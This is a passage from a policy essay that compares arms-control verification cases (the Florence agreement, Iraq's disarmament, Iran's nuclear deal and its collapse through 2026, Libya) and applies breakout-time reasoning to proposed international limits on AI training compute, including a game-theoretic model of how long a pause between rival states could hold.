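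Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought the inspections worked. The French admission dates from 1921–22, when the Allies were still united and much of Germany's work in the Soviet Union had not begun, so it is weak evidence about the later years. The inspections were also politically damaging because Germans resented them. Time's *Momentous Transition* described some 200 Allied officers touring Germany for seven years, each with his own car and a German chauffeur. The resentment was greater because the treaty had presented German disarmament as the first step towards a general limitation of arms, and the Allies never took the next step.

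### The Florence agreement of 1996

The states that had fought over Yugoslavia all accepted ceilings on their heavy weapons. The Dayton peace accords required them to negotiate the limits and provided default figures in case they failed. The baseline for these figures was the existing holdings of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro.

| Party | Ceiling as a share of the baseline |
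|---|---|
| Federal Republic of Yugoslavia | 75% |
| Croatia | 30% |
| Bosnia: the Bosniak–Croat Federation | 20% |
| Bosnia: Republika Srpska | 10% |

The first two figures, and Bosnia's total of 30 percent, come from the Office of the High Representative's *Annex 1B*, which divided Bosnia's share two to one between the Federation and Republika Srpska. The ratio between the three states was therefore 5:2:2, and it remained the basis of the agreement they signed in Florence on 14 June 1996. If Republika Srpska had fought beside Yugoslavia, and the Federation beside Croatia, the Serb side would have had 85 weapons for every 50 on the other side. This was still much closer to equal than the balance in 1991, when the Serb side had inherited most of the old Yugoslav army's heavy weapons.

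The parties modelled the agreement on the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, according to Konstanty and Schreiber (2006) in the magazine of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The parties exchanged information on their forces and inspected each other with the OSCE's help. In a press release on the completed reductions, the OSCE reported that there had been 185 inspections since August 1996 and that the parties had got rid of more than 5,700 artillery pieces and 60 combat aircraft, among other weapons, slightly more than the ceilings required.

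The agreement was still in force 25 years later, when the Croatian Foreign Ministry's *The Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control* (2021) called it one of the region's key security mechanisms. By then the parties had taken over most of the work from the OSCE, which suggests more strongly than a government's anniversary statement that they found the agreement useful.

The agreement probably lasted because of several conditions that Versailles lacked. Every party could inspect its former enemies, so a government that turned inspectors away risked losing its own right to inspect them. The binding ceilings were on tanks, artillery and aircraft, much easier to count than soldiers. The parties also had more guns than they could afford to maintain. Above all, NATO had troops in Bosnia, so nobody's survival depended on an exact count, and later governments in the region wanted to join the European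 Union or NATO. The agreement may have helped to keep the peace, but it would have been much harder to sustain without these conditions. It also covered only the states that signed it. In 1998 and 1999 Yugoslavia fought two opponents outside the agreement, first Kosovo Albanian guerrillas and then NATO.

### Ukraine: a cap on one side

The limits proposed for Ukraine's army are closer to those in the Treaty of Versailles than to those in the Florence Agreement, because they apply to one country and leave its stronger enemy free to arm. The proposed limits have changed a great deal since the first negotiations after Russia's full-scale invasion.

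| Proposal | Cap on Ukraine's armed forces |
|---|---|
| Istanbul draft, April 2022: Russia's figure | 85,000 |
| Istanbul draft, April 2022: Ukraine's figure | 250,000 |
| American 28-point plan, November 2025 | 600,000 |
| European counter-proposal, November 2025 | 800,000 in peacetime |
| 20-point draft published by Ukraine, December 2025 | 800,000 in peacetime |

The Istanbul drafts also covered weapons. Russia wanted to limit Ukraine to 342 tanks, while Ukraine proposed 800. The later 20-point draft, which Russia had not accepted at the end of 2025, would cap Ukraine's army at 800,000. President Volodymyr Zelensky had put the army at about 880,000 in early 2025, so the cap would require a cut of less than a tenth. Ukraine might struggle to pay for an army that large in peacetime, so the cap would restrict it little.

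An inaccurate count also matters less when the cap is high. At 800,000, a 5 percent error would be 40,000 soldiers, which is many, but not enough to transform the balance with Russia. At 85,000, the same 40,000 would increase the army by almost half. With the lower cap, Russia would have demanded very close inspection, and it would still have had to worry about the hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian veterans living at home, who could return to service within weeks but would not appear in any count of the barracks.

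Close inspection would be dangerous for Ukraine because Russia has repeatedly fired missiles at its barracks and training grounds, and a list of units and their locations would make such strikes easier. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is close to its most severe here, which favours a neutral monitor who reports only whether the total is below the limit. Under the 28-point plan, a Peace Council headed by President Donald Trump would monitor the agreement, and violations would bring sanctions. But the plan had no counting rules, so it left open whether the cap covered the National Guard, border guards or reservists in training.

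That gap could hurt Ukraine even if it kept to the limit. Russia could include the National Guard in its own count, announce a violation and treat it as a reason to attack. Fetter and Garwin expected tags to make such false accusations less likely, and an agreed count by a monitor could do the same for soldiers. Ukraine therefore has its own reasons to want precise rules and a credible monitor that Russia could not obstruct. In 2022 Russia asked for a rule that the countries guaranteeing Ukraine's security, which were to include Russia, could act only if all of them agreed.

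## What happens when a state gives up weapons but keeps the means to make them?

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, but Iraqi chemists still knew how to make them. A state that disarms keeps its engineers, and it usually also keeps factories and equipment with civilian uses, such as pesticide plants that could make nerve agents, or centrifuges that make reactor fuel but could also enrich uranium for bombs. The danger of this latent capacity depends on the breakout time, which is how long the state would need to make the weapons again.

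Breakout time matters because nobody can respond to a violation instantly. Inspectors have to notice it, governments have to agree on what to do, and their response has to take effect. The agreement therefore protects the other side only if

time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to work < breakout time

If the cheat finishes first, it may have a weapon that deters the others from punishing it.

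Inspections and disputes can use up much of the time available to stop a state from building a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to check stocks of highly enriched uranium every month, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran Signals Willingness to Dilute Enriched Uranium in Exchange for Sanctions Relief*. A state that starts cheating the day after a visit therefore has about 30 days before the next one. Under the 2015 agreement with Iran, a dispute over access to a suspicious site could last another 24 days, and UN sanctions took 30 days to return. That makes 84 days before the sanctions have any effect. A state with a breakout time of two months would have finished by then, but if it needed a year, other governments would still have about nine months to apply pressure or use force.

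### Iraq destroys its weapons in secret

The Security Council passed resolution 687 just after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The resolution banned Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, any work on nuclear weapons, and ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, along with the plants that made them. Iraq could keep its army, its shorter-range missiles and its civilian industry, under long-term monitoring. The ban on its oil exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

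Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. The IAEA then dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with everything else. Inspectors arrived without notice, questioned scientists, and compared Iraq's declarations with the sales records of foreign suppliers. Inspectors later put cameras and sensors in factories that could return to weapons work. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop a team from photographing trucks that were carrying undeclared calutrons, large electromagnetic devices for enriching uranium. Over seven years, Iraq destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent under the commission's supervision.

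In the summer of 1991, Iraq had secretly destroyed many other weapons, including missiles, chemical munitions and its biological weapons, without inspectors and mostly without usable records. It wanted to hide how large its programmes had been. When it admitted part of this in March 1992, inspectors had to dig up fragments in the desert and count them. The commission eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied, but it could not count liquids that Iraq had poured into the ground.

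Iraq also went on lying about its biological programme. The commission learned that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons but denied loading any weapons with them. In August Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents on a chicken farm and claimed that Kamel had hidden them there. It also admitted filling 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents.

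Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered all the banned weapons destroyed. His claim was essentially true, but it had much less influence than the documents, which showed that Iraq had deceived the inspectors for four years.

### Proving that something no longer exists

Inspectors checked Iraq's claims by adding up what it had made or imported, then subtracting what it had used in its war with Iran, what it had destroyed under supervision and what it said it had destroyed in secret. Each of these figures was uncertain, so a remainder could mean either hidden weapons or bad bookkeeping.

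An Iraqi air force document that inspectors found in 1998 indicated that Iraq had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs in the war with Iran, while Iraq had declared 19,500. Hans Blix, who headed the inspections by then, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. He said Iraq had to explain the difference, but he did not claim that the bombs existed. Even if Iraq was telling the truth, it could hardly explain the difference 15 years after a chaotic war.

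Searches could not settle whether Iraq was hiding weapons either. Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. They made more than 700 visits and found no stockpiles. If a government had thought it 80 percent likely that Iraq was hiding weapons, and that this many visits had a 50 percent chance of finding any that existed, it should still have thought hidden weapons 67 percent likely after the visits found nothing. Finding nothing could reassure a suspicious government only if the visits were much more likely than that to find hidden weapons.

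The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country and interviewed its scientists and leaders, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no evidence that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. American troops later found several thousand old chemical shells, mostly corroded leftovers from before 1991. These shells would have looked like proof of cheating if UN inspectors had found them before the war.

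The survey also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan for this. The concern about Iraq's latent capacity was reasonable. But sanctions and inspections had worked better than the governments applying them believed, and that capacity had shrunk. The survey judged that Iraq's ability to restart its nuclear programme had declined steadily after 1991.

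Saddam told American interrogators that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the inspectors. To deter Iran, he wanted it to believe he might have the weapons, but he also wanted the Security Council to believe he didn't. He also had reason to be wary of openness, since American intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Coe and Vaynman's worry about what inspectors learn therefore applied to Iraq too.

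A state that destroys weapons in secret loses their military value but gets no credit for disarming. Iraq would have found it easier to prove that it had destroyed weapons in 1991 if it had let UNSCOM watch. Doubts also remained about the IRA's arsenal, but the commissioners there had handled the weapons and seen them destroyed.

### What the 2015 agreement left Iran

Iran reached its nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015. The main limits lasted for different periods.

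| What the agreement limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest model, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, measured as uranium gas | 15 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | None | 15 years |
| Centrifuge parts | IAEA monitors production | 20 years |
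| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitors production | 25 years |

The American government estimated that these limits raised Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. It is possible to check this roughly. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to about 90 percent for a bomb. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, using a value for each kilogram of uranium that depends on its share x of uranium-235:

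V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The work needed to enrich uranium is the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the starting uranium, each multiplied by its weight. If the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, producing enough material for one bomb (25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's reference amount) takes about 5,360 units of work from natural uranium. It takes only about 1,920 from uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, because nearly two-thirds of the work is already done.

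| | Before the agreement | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,000 | 5,060 |
| Work per year, at 0.9 units each | 9,000 | 4,550 |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | Several tonnes | 300 kg |
| Work left to do for one bomb | 1,920 | 4,420 |
| Breakout time | 2.6 months | 11.7 months |

Halving the number of centrifuges explains only part of the gain. Iran also shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, so it would have had to start a bomb largely from natural uranium. Both estimates leave out the time needed to build a working weapon, so they understate how long Iran would have needed. They also assume that Iran would use its declared plants and could not quickly reinstall the roughly 13,000 centrifuges it had put into storage. The IAEA watched the stored machines, and it monitored centrifuge workshops and uranium mills to make it hard for Iran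 to supply a secret plant.

The agreement was also meant to speed up decisions about violations. If a party complained to the Security Council that Iran had seriously broken its commitments, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. This *snapback* was well designed to deal with Iranian cheating, but Iran had no comparable penalty to use if the United States stopped keeping its side of the deal.

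The limits expired on set dates, whether or not anyone trusted Iran by then. President Barack Obama conceded in 2015 that breakout time might fall almost to zero after about 13 years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that parties who expect a limit to lapse on a fixed date can prepare in the meantime. Iran could continue research on better centrifuges, within limits, during the first ten years. Finke also notes that withdrawal clauses usually require notice, which gives the other parties time to adjust. The Iran agreement was a political commitment without such a clause, and the American exit took effect on the day President Donald Trump announced it.

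### From the American exit to the war of 2026

Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. Until then, the IAEA had found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water, which Iran corrected. Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade. It then broke them one at a time, beginning in July 2019 with those on its uranium stock and enrichment level. It was enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. In between, it stopped applying the rules that gave inspectors wider access.

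By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By the formula above, this uranium had already had about 98 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and it was enough for about ten bombs. A hall of 1,000 of Iran's oldest centrifuges would need about six years to make material for one bomb from natural uranium. Starting from the 60 percent stock, it would need about seven weeks, so a secret plant that would have been nearly useless under the agreement was now a serious danger.

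Iran announced most of these steps, and the IAEA reported them within weeks. But the other governments had no response that stopped Iran, so breakout time fell from a year to a week or two.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its separate obligations on undeclared nuclear material. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a bomb, but Israel argued that Iran was so close to one that waiting was too dangerous. Fearon and Powell both describe preventive wars as starting this way.

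The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, and a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency on 2 July. Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process to restore UN sanctions on 28 August. Their right to use it was due to expire in seven weeks, which gave them a reason to act. The sanctions returned in late September, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. Iran and the agency had agreed in Cairo earlier that month on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared that agreement dead in November, according to the IAEA report that Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published in Persian.

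Talks resumed in early 2026. Anews' *Iran’s nuclear chief signals ‘possible dilution’ of 60% enriched uranium* (2026) reports that Iran hinted in February that it might dilute its uranium stock if all sanctions ended. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a ceasefire in April, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran reaffirmed that it would never develop nuclear weapons and agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The United States pledged to end all its sanctions. The two sides left the future of enrichment to a final deal to be negotiated within 60 days.

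Dilution would have helped a great deal, because uranium at 3.67 percent needs about 15 times as much further enrichment work for a bomb as uranium at 60 percent. But AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that, according to American officials who read out a draft, sanctions would be waived and not permanently ended. Iran would therefore have needed months of enrichment to undo the dilution, while the United States could have withdrawn the waivers it gave in return within a day.

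The parties never got that far. Under the memorandum, talks on a final deal could begin only after both sides had started to carry out other paragraphs, and an Iranian official said on 29 June that no nuclear talks had begun, according to Iran International's *Lebanon-Israel security annex calls for Hezbollah disarmament* (2026). A dispute over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz ended the memorandum. The United States accused Iran of attacking three commercial ships, bombed more than 80 targets and withdrew a 60-day waiver for Iranian oil more than six weeks early, Mint's *Trump calls Iran govt ‘cancer’* reports. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July and soon restored a naval blockade. Each government accused the other of breaking the deal first, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026).

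### The position at the start of December 2026

By December, inspectors had not returned to any of the enrichment sites bombed in 2025. They visited the Bushehr power station in September, but Iran says they cannot enter the damaged plants until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's conditions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. In November, the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

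The most worrying gap concerns an enrichment plant that inspectors were about to visit when the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium was still near Isfahan (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). In October he said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair its damaged plants. This is moderately reassuring, since satellites can detect construction at a known site but not a few dozen canisters of uranium in a tunnel.

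Iran now has the problem Iraq once had, which is proving that it isn't hiding anything. Even if it lets inspectors in and shows them 400 kg of enriched uranium, after about 18 months without any checks they will have to decide whether the rest is under rubble or in another tunnel.

Negotiations have stalled over the same stock. The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate it and not resume enrichment, while Iran will discuss the material but refuses to send it abroad. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what use an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes", according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). At the end of November he reported no new developments. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said he had not answered an offer of talks from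 Vice President JD Vance because Trump had torn up the last agreement Vance signed (TASS's *Iranian official reveals why Tehran did not respond to Vance’s proposal*). American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire almost daily, most of it unannounced, according to an NBC report relayed by Asharq Al-Awsat.

### Did the retained capacity doom the agreement?

Opponents of the 2015 agreement argue that it was bound to fail because it left Iran with centrifuges, trained staff and a research programme. They say Iran only had to wait for the limits to expire, and that the speed at which it expanded its nuclear programme after 2019 shows how little it had given up. Iran had also kept a secret archive of its earlier work on weapons, which would have been of little use to it if it had permanently abandoned the bomb. Israeli agents stole the archive in 2018.

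Defenders reply that the agreement did what it promised until the United States left. Iran's breakout time was about a year, inspectors could see its plants, and Iran kept to the main limits for a year after the United States stopped providing sanctions relief in return. They see the expansion as a response to the American exit. Because Iran carried it out openly and in stages, they think it was more likely trying to put pressure on Washington than racing for a bomb.

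The timing supports the defenders' case, because Iran had no reason to wait until July 2019 if it had intended to use its retained capacity as soon as possible. But the record covers only the first few years, when the limits were tightest and Iran had the most to gain from complying. Opponents worried mainly about the 2030s, when Iran would have had better centrifuges and no cap on its stock, and the record cannot show what it would have done then.

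The capacity Iran kept also let it respond to the American exit with a threat rather than just a complaint, and it made the agreement easier to attack in Washington, where critics could say that Iran still had its centrifuges. An agreement that banned enrichment might have avoided both problems, but Iran had refused one for more than ten years. The realistic alternative in 2015 was probably 10,000 running centrifuges and a shrinking breakout time.

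Bombing has not removed Iran's latent capacity either. The attacks wrecked the known plants and killed some of the scientists, so making a bomb would probably take Iran longer than it would have in May 2025, though nobody can measure how much longer. The attacks also made detection much slower. In May 2025, inspectors could have reported within weeks if the 60 percent uranium had moved, but now they might not know for months.

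### Libya and the fear of giving everything up

Libya tried complete disarmament. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and his longer-range missiles. American aircraft flew centrifuge parts and a bomb design out of the country within weeks. Sanctions ended, oil companies returned, and the United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

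In 2011 Gaddafi's army was about to attack rebels in Benghazi when NATO countries began bombing it under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's government had already said in March that the 2003 bargain was a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. Khamenei made a similar point in a speech that month, contrasting Gaddafi's surrender of his equipment with Iran's refusal to give up its own.

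The lesson is weaker than it looks, because Gaddafi had no bomb to give up. Many of his centrifuges were still in their crates, and Libya lacked the engineers to run thousands of them. Even without the deal, he might well have had no nuclear weapon by 2011. His mustard gas would have been little use against aircraft, and he still had some when he fell, partly in a declared stock awaiting destruction and partly in shells he had hidden from inspectors. Nuclear weapons also do not stop people from rising against their own government, as Libyans did, though a bomb might have kept NATO out.

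Gaddafi also benefited from the bargain for seven years, and refusing it had risks too. Saddam Hussein no longer had his weapons but never convinced anyone of this, and he lost power eight months before Gaddafi's announcement. Iran kept its plants and its uranium, and the United States and Israel attacked it twice in nine months. A state that could build a weapon but hasn't may be in the most dangerous position, because it alarms its enemies and cannot yet deter them.

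Governments may draw the stronger lesson anyway, and their belief affects negotiations even if it is wrong. The United States promised Libya better relations but never promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people, and no American president could have credibly done so. A leader in Tehran or Pyongyang who fears both a foreign attack and a revolt at home will therefore want to keep something that a later American president cannot take away by changing policy. In late 2026, Iran has this in its 440 kg of uranium, whose location no inspector can confirm.

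## What capacity would a limit on AI training leave, and how fast could it be used?

The 2015 nuclear agreement required Iran to store most of its centrifuges and ship most of its enriched uranium abroad. Proposed limits on AI training would leave much more in place. Companies would keep their chips, data centres, staff and finished models, and many of the chips would stay in daily use.

The limits would apply to the *training run*, the computation that produces or improves an AI model. Its size is measured in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Companies also use the same chips for *inference*, running a finished model to answer people's questions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours a limit on FLOP because regulators can apply it before a dangerous model exists. Tests of a finished model come later and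 can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. But the paper acknowledges that FLOP measure risk only indirectly, because better methods produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

### What the draft treaty would ban and what it would leave

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI far smarter than people, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

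| Size of the run | First training of a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each monitored run. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars. The ceiling is deliberately low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

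Companies could keep running those models. Developers have published many of them for anyone to download, and no treaty could recall those copies. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop people from improving the models much.

The chips would also stay, usually with their present owners. Each country would have 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to perform 10^24. Factories could keep making AI chips if monitors tracked the chips, although the United States and China could jointly cap yearly production.

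The treaty would ban research that makes training more efficient, but the people who did that research would still know how to do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work.

In the draft, Scher and colleagues consider a harsher alternative in which governments destroy the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needs to develop superintelligence. They prefer to keep the chips because today's AI systems are useful and they expect monitoring to work. They acknowledge the objection that keeping them could make breakout time too short for anyone to intervene.

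### How fast could 100,000 chips pass the limit?

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips in one cluster, and each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 7 hours, and one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 145 days.

The country could therefore reach the treaty's limit within a working day. That alone would not be very dangerous, because the draft sets the limit below the level at which its drafters expect danger. The time the country would need to build a dangerous system matters more, and nobody knows how large a training run that takes. If it takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, other governments would have almost five months to respond, provided they noticed the run as soon as it started.

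Better algorithms would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years the country could get the result of the 145-day run in about 16 days with the same chips.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time for the same result after two years |
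|---|---|
| None | 145 days |
| Twofold | 36 days |
| Threefold | 16 days |
| Fivefold | 6 days |

The rate is very uncertain, and an average hides sudden jumps. According to the same study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would cut 145 days to 20 with little warning. The draft includes a ban on research because it should slow the improvement, but a few people with ordinary computers could still work on new methods in secret.

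More chips would also shorten training. If the number of chips doubled every six months, the country would have 16 times as many after two years and could finish training in 9 days with the old algorithms, or in about one day if the algorithms also improved threefold each year. The optional cap on chip production may therefore matter as much as the limit on training.

The limit also goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in less than six years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less computing. The draft treaty lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

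The example leaves out the experiments a country would need before such a run and the refinement afterwards, so the real breakout time could be longer. It could also be shorter if the country started from a good existing model.

### Why a pause might have a time limit

A pause may become harder to keep even if both sides obey it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rival countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep accumulating chips. Either could secretly resume improving its AI.

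The follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying gets slower as the gap closes, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than six months. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed a, and copying closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month. The follower then catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. In Gan's full version, where research also speeds up as AI improves, this takes 12 months.

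That time is the leader's *response window*, in which it must discover that the follower is cheating and restart its own programme. The gap in ability stays the same during the pause, but computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. The window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

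Under a limit on AI training, the visible gap between the parties stays the same while the latent capacity behind it grows, so a government that watches only its lead will miss the danger. In Powell's account of preventive war, by contrast, the shift in the balance of power is visible.

Gan then asks whether both countries would join such a pause and keep to it. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to comply or cheat. When one country catches the other cheating in time, it restarts and they race after all. Before the cost of monitoring, the outcomes are worth this much to each country:

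| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Cheating successfully while the other waits | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the other cheats | 0.6 |

A country that discovers cheating will restart, because a race is worth more to it than waiting. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m a month, and the window is w months long, it catches a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught gets 1.0 and one who isn't gets 3.2, so cheating doesn't pay if

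m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w

With a 12-month window, a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, and monitoring costs it 27m, so neither will accept an m above about 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months long, and it becomes shorter than that in month 18.9.

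| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After two years, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would prefer to race.

### How far to trust the 18.9 months

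Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. Gan chose the values in the game, and nobody has evidence of what governments would give up for survival or control of advanced AI. The model also assumes that findings are always true, that a country can restart without delay, and that a cheating leader would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage, no matter when during the pause it began cheating.

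| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

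The exact date therefore means little. The general result is more reliable, since the window shrinks under almost every assumption Gan tries. But it depends on computing power growing during the pause. If the draft treaty's cap on chip production kept computing power constant, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling.

A second weakness is that the model counts the follower's cheating as a success once the follower overtakes the paused leader, even if the leader still finishes first. In Gan's scenario, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that outperforms human scientists, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating. The 18.9 months applies only if a temporary lead has value in itself, perhaps because a country could use it against its rival.

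The threat to restart is also less credible the more dangerous a race looks. The game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. In the AI Futures scenario behind the model, that chance is about 80 percent, and the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race it. A race would look survivable enough for the threat to work only after six months of safety research, and the pause would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The governments most willing to sign such an agreement are probably those most afraid of a race, so they would also be the most reluctant to enforce it by racing.

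The draft treaty would instead respond to violations with sanctions first, and would allow sabotage or military attacks on data centres as a last resort. But an attack on a data centre in China or the United States would risk war between nuclear powers, so a government might doubt that threat too.

In Gan's model, a country's chips are also its only means of responding to a rival that cheats. A country that lost its chips while its rival kept them would be defenceless, but everyone would have more time if both lost theirs.

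### Leaving the agreement legally

A country may also leave openly. Finke assumes a limit on training like the draft treaty's but recommends a fixed term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could also withdraw after four months' notice.

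Finke chose four months so that members could leave in time if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. The draft treaty has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. Before it leaves, a country must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

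A short notice period lets members respond to an outsider, while a long one protects them from each other. In the example above, a country that gave four months' notice and then started a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would finish almost nine months after its announcement. Two years into the agreement, if algorithms improved threefold a year, it would finish about four and a half months after its announcement.

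A country that withdrew from the draft treaty would start with no large clusters, but only if it complied. A country that wants to withdraw to build advanced AI has a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but do not include them in the draft.

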